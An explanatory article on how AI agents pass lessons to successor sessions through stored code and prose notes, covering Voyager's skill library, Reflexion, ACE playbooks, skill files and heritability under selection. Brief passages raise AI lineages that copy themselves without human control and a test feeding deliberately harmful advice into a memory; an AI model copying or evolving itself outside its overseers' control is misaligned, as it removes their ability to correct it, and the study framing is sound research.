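# Executable skill code and natural-language summaries as inheritance channels between AI agents

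## What one AI agent can leave to the next, and how accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act: the prompts it starts from, the tools it can call, the files where it keeps notes, and the control code that connects them. Training gives the model its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. In most agents the weights don't change between tasks, so an agent that learns something in one task and needs it in a later one has to write it to a file. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of memory as what turns a static model into an agent that adapts.

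A successor is an agent that starts from files an earlier agent left. A chain of successors forms a lineage, and each step in it is a generation. The successor can simply be a new session of the same model. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial for academic laboratories, describes projects in which Claude works for days across many sessions. Each new session reads the project's instructions and a progress file, then continues with the code and tests from where the last session stopped. The progress file lists finished tasks, known limitations and failed approaches. Anthropic considers the failed approaches the most important entries, because without them later sessions would repeat them. One sample entry records that a certain equation solver was unsuitable for the problem and names its replacement. This arrangement produced a piece of cosmology software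 in a few days.

An inheritance channel is any stored material that makes a successor resemble its predecessor. The code channel consists of programs and tool implementations that the successor runs, and the prose channel consists of notes, instructions, reflections and summaries that it reads. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of programs, while Reflexion keeps the model's written criticisms of its own attempts.

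The accuracy of these channels matters most for agents that might one day copy themselves without human control. What such agents could pass on would limit what selection could preserve or improve in their descendants. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two partner institutions warned in April 2026 that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, though Boudry disputed this in the same journal. Most of the evidence, however, comes from laboratory systems in which researchers start every generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this situation by assuming that people control which of a program's proposed descendants run, but not which ones it proposes.

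### The parts that are read and the parts that run

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents the state of an agent at step t as four components, (M, C, T, W). M is the model's weights. C is the text the model reads while it works, such as prompts, memories and written procedures. T is the tools and skills the agent can run, and W is the architecture, including the control code that determines which component runs when.

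They distinguish C, declarative material that influences the model's reasoning as text, from T, executable material that adds to what the agent can do. A written example of how to use a tool belongs to C, and the function behind the tool belongs to T. A procedure written as a plain-language recipe also belongs to C, but a workflow that software executes step by step belongs to W. In these terms, the prose channel carries C, and the code channel carries T and the executable part of W.

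The model's weights (M) are outside both channels, which complicates measurement. Two agents with the same weights will resemble each other a good deal even if they share no files, so only resemblance that changes when the files change counts as inheritance through a channel. Files make this comparison easy to run because, as Lin and colleagues note, edits to text are reversible, while nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. An experimenter can swap one note for another, observe the difference, and put the first note back.

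### One lesson in four kinds of file

Take a small lesson: how to search a shop's website for a product. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, gave an agent tasks on simulated websites and had the model turn its successful attempts into Python functions. One of them, in simplified form, looks like this:

```python
def search_shop(box, words):
    """Look for a product in the shop."""
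    click(box)
    fill(box, words)
    keyboard_press("Enter")
```

The function takes the label of the page's search box and the words to search for. It clicks on the box, types the words and presses Enter. The agent's software adds the function to the action space, the list of operations the model can choose from, alongside built-in ones such as clicking and scrolling. From then on, the model can run a search by writing a single line.

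Commercial systems usually present such a function to the model through a tool definition. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, requires a name, a prose description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs that the tool accepts:

```json
{
  "name": "search_shop",
  "description": "Searches the shop and opens the results page. Use it when a task names a product. It does not compare prices or put anything in the basket.",
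  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"words": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["words"]
  }
}
```

The implementation, here the Python function with the box's label filled in, is stored separately from the definition. Under the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, a server holds the implementation, and the model works from the definition and the results the server returns. A tool is thus a program with a prose description. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. Research systems also combine code with prose. *SkillWeaver* (2025) shows the model the first line of each stored function together with its docstring, the explanatory text inside the function. *SkillAny* (2026) pairs each function with a separate prose description.

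The lesson can also take the form of a note:

> Type only the main words for the product. If the results are unrelated, go back and try a synonym, the brand, or fewer words. Check the title and price before opening anything.

*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) stores advice of this sort for a shopping benchmark, and applies a "reshuffle test" to each candidate, which checks whether the method would still work if the shop's whole catalogue changed. A note that names one deodorant and its product code fails. Advice to search and buy the first result also fails, because it is too vague. But *SkillAny* stored nearly that procedure as a function that searches for a product and puts the first result on the wish list. The procedure isn't vague in code, since the function clicks on a particular button. The three-line function lacks the note's advice for a search that goes wrong, and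 it would be hard for a program to judge whether a page of results has "nothing to do with" the product without calling on a model.

A skill file can hold both. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description and continues with instructions in prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. For the shop, SKILL.md might read:

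```markdown
---
name: shop-search
description: Finds products in the shop. Use when a task names an item.
---
Run scripts/search_shop.py with the main words for the product.
If the results are irrelevant, try a synonym or the brand.
Check title and price before opening a result.
```

The agent loads this material in stages. At startup it reads only the names and descriptions of all its skills, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or piece of a word). It loads a skill's full instructions when it decides to use that skill, and opens the scripts and other files only as the task requires. The format has spread widely. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) assembled a corpus of 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files.

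Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, classify skills by the material that accompanies the main instructions. Text-backed skills come with references, examples or templates. Code-backed skills come with scripts, which make a subtask repeatable but need testing and upkeep like any other software. Hybrid skills have both, so their documents and code must be kept in agreement. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also count learned controllers as skills. The content of these controllers is stored in trained parameters, so they fall outside both the prose and code channels.

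Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that chooses the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent calls it. They use this definition to distinguish knowing how to do something (a skill) from knowing that something is true (a plain memory). In the shop tool, the Python function supplies the policy and stops after pressing Enter, but the condition for using it ("when a task names a product") appears only in the description. Even a skill that looks like pure code often depends on prose for the agent to use it at the right moment.

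### Copying, rewriting and acting

Skill code and natural-language summaries are both stored as text, which a computer copies exactly. If no model rewrites the files before a successor receives them, prose arrives as accurately as code. Accuracy becomes a problem when a model rewrites a file, and again when a model reads the file and acts on it.

Agents often rewrite their files. Hu and colleagues describe memory systems that extract what looks useful from an agent's history instead of keeping it verbatim, then merge overlapping entries, settle conflicts and discard what seems of little use. In compaction, a common case, the model replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. Copy fidelity is how much of the stored text survives from one generation to the next. If every rewriting keeps 95 percent of a note and the losses fall at random, about 36 percent is left after twenty generations.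 Models rewrite programs too, so copy fidelity matters for both channels. But a missing line may well make a program crash, while a note usually still reads well after losing a sentence.

Expression fidelity is how closely a successor's behaviour matches its predecessor's, given the same stored text. Fan and Lan point out that prose instructions guide an agent without the determinism of a formal programming language. They distinguish the artifact, a model's interpretation of it, the resulting performance in a particular situation, and the outcome of the task. Copy fidelity concerns only the artifact, while expression fidelity concerns the interpretation and the performance. The outcome is a poor guide to either of these, because two agents may both buy the right headphones when only one followed the stored text.

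Code leaves less to interpretation than a natural-language summary. Given the same inputs on the same page, `search_shop` makes the same click, types the same words and presses the same key, whichever model calls it. But Wang and colleagues found that agents might not use a new skill even on the task it came from. To test the skills, the researchers had to rewrite the task's opening steps so that the agent began by calling them.

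The study also shows that the same text can belong to either channel. One variant of the experiment put the programs in the agent's memory as text to consult, without adding them to the action space. The agent often tried to call the functions anyway and failed, because the surrounding software did not support them. The written notes in the same study also contain many lines that look like code, such as commands to fill in or click on numbered elements of a page.

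Prose can quote a program exactly, and a program can include a comment such as "ask the owner before paying". The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, but a model that reads the file may act on it. The claim that a trait passes "only through code" can therefore be true of what agents do in practice, but it would nearly always be false as a claim about what is possible.

An agent can accurately pass on a bad method, so high fidelity does not guarantee that the inherited material is good. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

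### Selection and heritability

Selection is a process in which some variants leave more successors than others because of how they behave. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, examines the usual conditions for it, which have been summarized since Darwin, perhaps most citedly in modern times by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The variation must also be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Lewontin at first required reproductive success itself to be heritable, but later required this only of the trait (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). Godfrey-Smith gives the reason: if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height no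 longer affects reproduction by then.

Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require variation to be random, and he sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection. A lineage can therefore meet them even if its agents edit their own notes on purpose and researchers choose the survivors. He also argues that selection does not need faithful copies. If the other conditions are met, parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Perfect copying would end the process because selection needs variation, a point that *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) applies to language models.

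Heritability measures the second condition by how strongly differences between parents predict differences between their offspring. With one parent per offspring, it is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's, which equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance among the parents. Suppose four shopping agents each leave a note, and the trait is the number of search results an agent checks before it buys.

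| Pair | Parent checks | Offspring checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 7 |

Both generations average 5. The parents' deviations from that average are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the offspring's are −1, −1, 0 and 2. The products of the paired deviations are 3, 1, 0 and 6, and their average, 2.5, is the covariance. The parents' squared deviations average 5, which is their variance. The slope is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

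Suppose that only C and D leave successors, two each, and that these behave as the table predicts. The parents average 7 checks, 2 above the old mean, and their successors average 6, so half of the advantage has passed on. Heritability depends on expression fidelity as well as copy fidelity. If every successor made 5 checks regardless of its note, the slope would be zero and selection would have no effect, even if every note were copied perfectly.

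A high slope does not guarantee change either. Suppose that each note loses something in the rewriting, and every successor makes one check fewer than in the table: 3, 3, 4 and 6. The slope is still 0.5, but the successors of C and D now average 5, exactly where the population began. Godfrey-Smith takes a case of this kind from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which heritability is 0.74 and the population stays as it was. The Price equation, a general accounting formula for evolutionary change, keeps the two effects apart:

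change in the mean = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Z is the parent's trait value, and w is its number of successors relative to the average. ΔZ is the successors' average trait value minus the parent's, and E_w is the average of ΔZ across parents, with more weight for those that leave more successors. Selection contributes +2 in both cases, while transmission contributes −1 in the original table and −2 with the lossy rewriting.

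The slope also misleads when the most successful parents transmit their traits worst. Godfrey-Smith constructs a population of three short and three tall individuals, with heights of 1 and 2. Five of them have one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, a tall one, has seven, three of them short. Tall parents have more offspring and taller offspring on average, but the mean height stays at 1.5. A lineage of agents could fail to improve in the same way if its best performer kept notes so long and intricate that its successors' summaries left out half of them.

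## Voyager: a library of programs that passed a test

Voyager avoids losses of this kind because it stores its programs word for word and never summarizes them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, makes the decisions, and the model's weights never change. The agent stores what it learns in a skill library, a collection of programs it can retrieve for later tasks. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits Voyager with setting the pattern that robot skill libraries adopted.

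### How a program enters the library

GPT-4 first proposes a task, using a component that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt sets the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible and lists the agent's inventory, its surroundings, and the tasks it has completed and failed. It rules out building and planting because checking the result would require seeing the screen, and Voyager has no vision.

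GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can call basic commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, as well as programs already in the library. Voyager runs it in the game and sends any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4 so it can revise the function. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After receiving the error message, it changed the function to craft a wooden axe. In another, the game feedback showed that the agent was short of planks and sticks for a stone shovel, so GPT-4 added steps to make them.

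A separate instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run, but not the program, so it evaluates only the outcome. If the task is complete, Voyager adds the program to the library. Otherwise, this instance of GPT-4 writes a critique for the next attempt. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

The worked examples in Voyager's prompts include both a failed attempt at a wooden pickaxe and a later use of one. In the failed attempt, the agent has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but hasn't made the pickaxe. The critique tells it to combine three planks and two sticks at the table. A revised program that passes the check enters the library, here as `craftWoodenPickaxe`, and a larger skill can then call it. In simplified form:

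```javascript
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  if (!has(bot, "wooden_pickaxe")) {
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);      // the older skill
  }
  await equip(bot, "wooden_pickaxe");
  const stone = await exploreUntil(bot, DOWNWARD, 60, seesStone);
  if (stone) await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);
}
```

The larger function just calls the older one by name, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out the recipe again. A program for a stone pickaxe could call `mineCobblestone` in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that composing skills this way compounds the agent's abilities.

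So that a program can be found later, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, describes it in at most six sentences. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to solve it. Voyager combines this suggestion with feedback from the game, finds the five programs with the closest descriptions, and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. In a test with 309 samples, the relevant program came first 80.2 percent of the time and was among the first five 96.5 percent of the time. A successor can't use a program it doesn't find, and in Voyager finding it depends on two pieces of prose, the description and the suggestion.

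### What the library contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier kinds of agent, which they adapted to Minecraft. The strongest was AutoGPT, a popular program that divides a goal into subgoals. In 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of writing code, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents (revised to 3.1 times in the journal version, Wang, Xie and colleagues 2024). Voyager also advanced faster through the technology tree, the game's progression from wooden to stone, iron and diamond tools. On average, it made a wooden tool after 6 iterations and an iron tool after 21, compared with 92 and 135 for AutoGPT. Only Voyager reached diamond tools, in one of three runs.

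Voyager differed from its competitors in several ways at once, so Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced six of its components, one at a time. When they replaced the automatic curriculum with random tasks, the agent found 93 percent fewer items. A hand-written sequence of tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum. Removing the self-check reduced the number of items found by 73 percent, more than removing either the error messages or the game feedback did. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

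Without the library, the agent's discoveries levelled off in the later stages. The library made little difference early on. The agent without it reached wooden, stone and iron tools after 7, 9 and 29 iterations, compared with 6, 11 and 21 for the full system. The agent without the library never made a diamond tool, but the full system made one in only one of three runs, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

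Two more experiments tested inheritance more directly. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before. They also gave the library to AutoGPT. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table shows the number of successes, with average iterations in parentheses.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with library | AutoGPT |
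|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 (19) | 2 (36) | 1 (39) | 0 |
| Golden sword | 3 (18) | 3 (30) | 1 (30) | 0 |
| Lava bucket | 3 (21) | 3 (27) | 0 | 0 |
| Compass | 3 (18) | 3 (26) | 2 (30) | 0 |

In the new world, Voyager inherited the stored programs and the descriptions that index them, but no items or tools from before. It also still had its self-check and its basic game commands, which are not part of the library. GPT-4 had to break each task into subgoals, choose among the retrieved programs and write code to connect them. Wang and colleagues warn in their code repository that the list of subgoals is occasionally illogical, and suggest generating it again.

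The library cut the number of iterations by 22 to 40 percent on the three tasks that both versions of Voyager always completed, but the version without it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about Minecraft in training and could write the missing programs again, so the library mostly made the successor faster.

AutoGPT went from no successes to four when it received the library. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that other agents can simply plug the library in. AutoGPT used GPT-4 to choose subgoals and received error messages and game feedback, but it had no self-check. It treated a subgoal as complete if the program ran without an error, even if the program had achieved nothing, which probably explains part of its low score. With the library, AutoGPT still did much worse than Voyager did without one (4 successes against 11), so the rest of the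 agent mattered more here than the library.

### What the programs preserve and omit

The stored programs preserve details that a summary could easily omit. `fillBucketWithWater` finds water, walks to it, looks at it, equips the bucket and then uses the bucket. The game's interface requires the agent to face the water before using the bucket. `catchFiveFishSafely` casts the line five times and repeats any cast that the game cancels. A successor can run either program without knowing why it has these steps.

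An agent that inherits the library also inherits its mistakes. `craftWoodenPlanks` checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none, but it doesn't check again afterwards, so it requests planks of an undefined type and fails. The agent presumably already had a log when the program passed its test, so the faulty branch never ran. Another stored program equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one, although GPT-4's instructions warn against such assumptions. The self-check can also keep a working program out of the library. For example, it sometimes failed to recognize spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

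When a task fails, Voyager keeps only its name, in the curriculum's list of failures, and adds neither the attempted programs nor the critiques to the library. GPT-4 also has to explain why its last version failed before it writes a new one, but the library receives only the final function. The agent's goals stay in the curriculum's prompt, which forbids digging a shelter even at night because the agent is supposed to keep exploring. A successor with the library alone would inherit several ways to mine stone but no preference about whether to dig a shelter. Some programs do contain conditions, such as stopping when there is no water nearby, but these cover only whether a step can work, not whether the agent should take it.

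Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such omissions in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*. Their agent at Apple, AMP1+, controls robots and can leave notes and Python code in a folder for later attempts. They let it practise each of 42 simulated two-armed tasks up to 48 times, then tested it on new layouts, using the best of five practice runs. Success rose from 26.4 percent without the folder to 84.1 percent with it. Withholding only the notes at test time lowered success to 64.0 percent, and withholding only the code lowered it to 71.2 percent.

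The result changed when agents knew about the restriction during practice. Agents limited to code reached 81.0 percent, and agents limited to notes reached 82.2 percent. The code-only agents put their observations in comments, while the notes-only agents described procedures precisely enough for a later agent to recreate the code. This suggests that programs lack reasons and warnings mainly because agents have somewhere else to put them, which Voyager's library does not provide.

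Failed attempts, which Voyager's library does not keep, can also be useful. In one task, AMP1+ had to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row without being told that the tile must be the right way up. It compared the final images of a failed attempt and a successful one, noticed that the tile's symbol was upside down in the failure, and recorded which end was the top. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 10 to 100 percent after it learned this and one more rule, about opening the gripper.

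Bagherieh and colleagues also ran a modern counterpart of the AutoGPT experiment, giving weaker models the folders that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. With these folders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, up from 47.2 percent with folders from its own practice, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 19.8 to 42.7 percent. Neither matched the 84.1 percent that Opus achieved with the same files, so performance still depends heavily on the model using the folder, even when it contains code.

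### Programs and the interfaces they call

A stored program works only while the commands it calls keep the same names and behaviour. Voyager's fishing program repeats a cancelled cast only if the error message reads exactly "Fishing cancelled". If the developers of the game interface reworded that message, the program would stop at the first cancelled cast. A note to try again after a cancelled cast would probably still work, because a model could recognize the new message.

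In *Muscle Memory for Agents*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Lanka and colleagues (2026) at Google Cloud turn a user's recurring requests into specialist agents, which are Python modules that each contain a prompt and make their own calls to a model. One specialist's code for a statistical test crashed because it named an argument `continuity` instead of `use_continuity`. The specialist had passed several quality checks, but these used models to review its output and did not run the code it wrote. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest running such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for tests.

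Developers can also keep the interface fixed and supply its documentation with the programs. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), a coding agent receives 28 bundles of robot skills, along with a written contract for the tools, a catalogue, six manuals and a file listing the exact interface that a validator uses to check the agent's programs. These documents and a guide to the workflow format take up 126 kilobytes in one run. The manuals contain argument names, units and known pitfalls, much of which an agent would have to guess if it received only the programs.

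### Testing and reuse in 2026

Finding the right program is still a problem. The specialists in *Muscle Memory for Agents* each have an embedding, as Voyager's programs do, and a short list of yes-or-no questions for choosing between close matches. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues tested them in 90 conversations with simulated users. A specialist responded in 8 of the 40 cases that didn't resemble its training material, and in 36 of the 50 that did. A model acting as judge preferred the specialist's answer to the ordinary assistant's in 32 of those 36 cases. Qin and colleagues report a similar weakness in a robot system with over a hundred documented tools. Its agents almost always wrote valid calls but chose the right tool much less often.

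Many robot systems test programs more thoroughly than Voyager did. Voyager adds a program to its library after one success and has no step for removing it if it later fails. RAX, a system that Qin and colleagues describe, practises a skill on a physical robot and writes tests to check whether conditions are right to start the program and whether the program succeeded. The skill must complete one recorded run without human help before it joins the library. RAX reused four skills to tidy a room, supplying new object positions and writing code to connect the stages. Another system, RATs, promotes or demotes skills after repeated successes or failures, so selection continues after a program enters the library. ASPIRE records what each basic operation did to help locate faults, and keeps a repair only if it passes validation.

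Some systems remove the model from the final run. In ACE-CaP-0, a coding agent develops a robot program through trials, and the program is then frozen. The frozen programs still read the robot's sensors, and they succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on eight real tasks. Because no model has to interpret the code, expression fidelity is about as close to perfect as the code channel allows, but the program can't invent a new approach when one is needed.

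When agents do write new programs, they copy heavily from what they inherit. Qin and colleagues describe a study in which coding agents received general robot skills and expert scripts, and between 76 and 96 percent of the lines in their first programs matched the supplied code. The three models that wrote the most new code also gained the most from two rounds of feedback, though this may only reflect differences in ability.

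The benefit of a library varies widely. In one robot study, nine stored helper functions raised success from 55 to 59 percent on the tasks that had produced them. In another, 136 skills from other tasks raised the average success of new programs from 44.1 to 69.1 percent. In a third, giving agents code and notes from related tasks raised success from 1.67 to 16.39 percent, but success was 18.33 percent when the researchers deliberately mismatched the material and the tasks. The benefit there apparently didn't depend on matching the material to similar tasks.

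Stricter tests don't guarantee progress either. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent revised its robot skills over 123 rounds. Every accepted change passed a replay of earlier failures, a paired comparison and a test on new tasks, but the agent never completed its target task.

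## Reflexion and ACE: lessons kept as text, and how rewriting erases them

A failed attempt produces no working program to store, but an agent can still keep a note about what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent design from the same year as Voyager that learns only through such notes. A model attempts a task, and an evaluator, which can be another model, a set of tests or a simple rule, decides whether it succeeded. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of it and writes a note diagnosing the failure. The agent reads this note before trying again. It usually keeps only its last one to three notes, because the models of the time couldn't read much text at once.

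In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then left to look for a lamp. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it tried twice to use one. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. The diagnosis is questionable, since the agent had overlooked the lamp while standing in front of it, and searching in a different order wouldn't necessarily have helped. But the reflection also gave the lamp's location, which was enough for the next attempt to succeed.

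### What the notes add

Unlike Voyager's library, a reflection can record which plan failed, what the agent wrongly believed, and what it should try instead. The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 attempts with reflections, but stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt without them.

But the notes depended on good feedback. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 percent without Reflexion and 68 percent with it. In the full system, the model wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, the model had to reflect without knowing whether its program worked, and success fell to 52 percent because it kept editing programs that were already correct. With the tests but no reflections, it solved 60 percent, the same as without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reflections didn't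 help, and the researchers stopped after four attempts.

Such a reflection is also tied to one task. Knowing that the lamp is on desk 1 is useless in another room. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) derived general rules by having GPT-4 compare failed and successful attempts across many tasks. The model can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. Each rule starts with a count of two, and the agent drops it if the count reaches zero.

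### How a rewrite loses the text

An agent that collects rules over many tasks soon has a long text to maintain. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory system from 2025, has a model rewrite the whole text after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for everyday purposes such as email, music and payments. At step 60 the stored text had 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent scored by an agent with no stored text.

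Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. It can happen at every rewrite because the model's output replaces the old file. The model has to write out again each entry it keeps, and any entry it omits, deliberately or not, is missing from every later version. The omitted entry could be an owner's instruction as easily as a tip about playlists. If one rewrite in a hundred collapsed the text, the chance of at least one collapse over a hundred generations, each with one rewrite, would be 63 percent. Successors could recover the lost text only if someone had kept an old copy.

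Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a single case of this, so it is unclear how often it happens. In their main comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4 to 51.9 percent.

The ACE paper also describes a slower tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization makes instructions short and generic. In earlier work by Gao and colleagues on prompts for writing software tests, optimization kept producing nearly the same instruction, to create tests that check whether methods behave as expected. That instruction applies to any program and omits whatever was particular to the one being tested. If the notes of different lineages converge on it, there are no differences between them for selection to act on.

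A rewrite can keep useless details as well as lose useful ones, so even brief text can be too specific. GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises a whole prompt and keeps the best versions, produced AppWorld instructions that read in part like leftovers from individual training tasks. For example, its advice on organizing files suggests moving those created in March to a folder called Rome and those from April to one called Santorini.

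### Small additions, merged by software

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, stores its lessons as a list of separate entries, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call a playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it helped and how often it did harm. An entry in this format might read:

```
[ctx-00263] helpful=4 harmful=0 ::
To collect every item from a paged list, keep requesting
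pages until one comes back empty. Never assume a fixed number.
```

The same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any error messages and test results, then works out what went wrong. It also marks whether each entry the Generator used was helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator then writes new entries for whatever the playbook lacks, but is told not to regenerate the playbook. Ordinary software gives each new entry an identifier, adds it to the list and updates the counters. It also compares the entries' embeddings to find and merge near-duplicates.

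The lesson about pages comes from a worked example in ACE's prompts. An agent had to count the playlists in a music account, and its code requested exactly ten pages. The code ran without an error but found only 10 of the 23 playlists. In another example, an agent had to add up payments to roommates and identified the roommates by searching payment descriptions for words such as "rent". Its total was 79 instead of 1,068. According to the resulting entry, later agents should look up relationships in the phone's contacts and never infer them from payment descriptions. A stored program that used the contacts would give the right total, but an agent writing a different program would get no warning from it against the shortcut of searching descriptions.

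ACE raised the average AppWorld score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, from 42.4 to 59.4 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for GEPA. ACE did nearly as well (57.2 percent) when the Reflector couldn't see the correct solutions, presumably because running code gives a good deal of feedback by itself. On FiNER, which requires labelling figures in financial documents and lacks such feedback, ACE without the correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent when it updated the playbook during the test.

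Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran ACE without the small additions to measure their effect. The table gives the results on AppWorld's normal test set. A scenario is a group of related tasks and counts as complete only if the agent completes all of them.

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 63.7 | 42.9 |
| ACE without incremental updates | 67.3 | 46.4 |
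| ACE with incremental updates | 76.2 | 64.3 |

Incremental updating accounts for 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained in task completion. Removing both the separate Reflector and the repeated passes through the training tasks lowered task completion by 5.4 points, so the way the agent stored its lessons mattered more than the extra steps it used to find them.

Some bad advice in the playbook lowered accuracy only slightly. On FiNER, ACE normally reached 78.3 percent accuracy. When the researchers told the Reflector to give harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1 percent, and it fell below that of the plain model only when the advice was harmful at every step. In a system that rewrites everything, by contrast, one bad step can erase the lessons from all the earlier steps.

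These results come mostly from large models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested ACE, GEPA and a related method on three models of about 8 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion. Across five kinds of task, the best of the three methods significantly beat simple baselines, such as asking the model to reason step by step, in only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On an instruction-following test, ACE raised one model's score by more than 20 points on the questions used to choose the playbook, but by less than one point on new questions. The methods helped less where the failures were more varied, which suggests that small models have trouble drawing a common lesson from different mistakes.

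### Exact copies of imperfect lessons

Later updates to an ACE playbook keep the wording of existing entries, so prose can pass through hundreds of generations almost unchanged. The remaining risk is that merging two similarly worded entries will drop an important exception that only one of them contains. How accurately prose is copied therefore depends largely on how the designer sets up the memory.

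The counters could be used to select among entries and remove harmful ones, but ACE makes limited use of them. The Curator can only add entries. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which extended ACE to four more benchmarks, reports that the published code appends entries without effective pruning, so the playbook can grow quickly. The paper's experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries.

A single harmful entry can do a lot of damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, examined a memory that a different system had built on WebShop. One stored procedure made the agent keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product, and deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

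The file format may also affect how much a model rewrites. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how to divide a large software project among many sessions. The first session expands the user's request into a list of features, and later sessions build them. According to ZenML's summary of the post, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 features, all initially marked as not passing. Anthropic stored this list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, rather than Markdown, a light format for ordinary documents. The training provider JR Academy reports that Anthropic chose JSON because the model is "less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite" JSON files.

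Perhaps the model has learned from its training data that people revise documents freely but change data files one value at a time. This is an engineering observation about models from late 2025, and it may not hold for later ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own "can go stale as models improve".

### The loss before the first copy

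Protecting a poor entry from later edits doesn't make it useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues separated these two problems with a stream of visual puzzles in which the agent must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions. The researchers varied what the model could see and do when it updated its memory, then tested it after 400 steps.

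| What the memory contains | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lessons that the model may rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons that it only adds to, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Lessons that it adds or deletes but doesn't edit | 64.0 |
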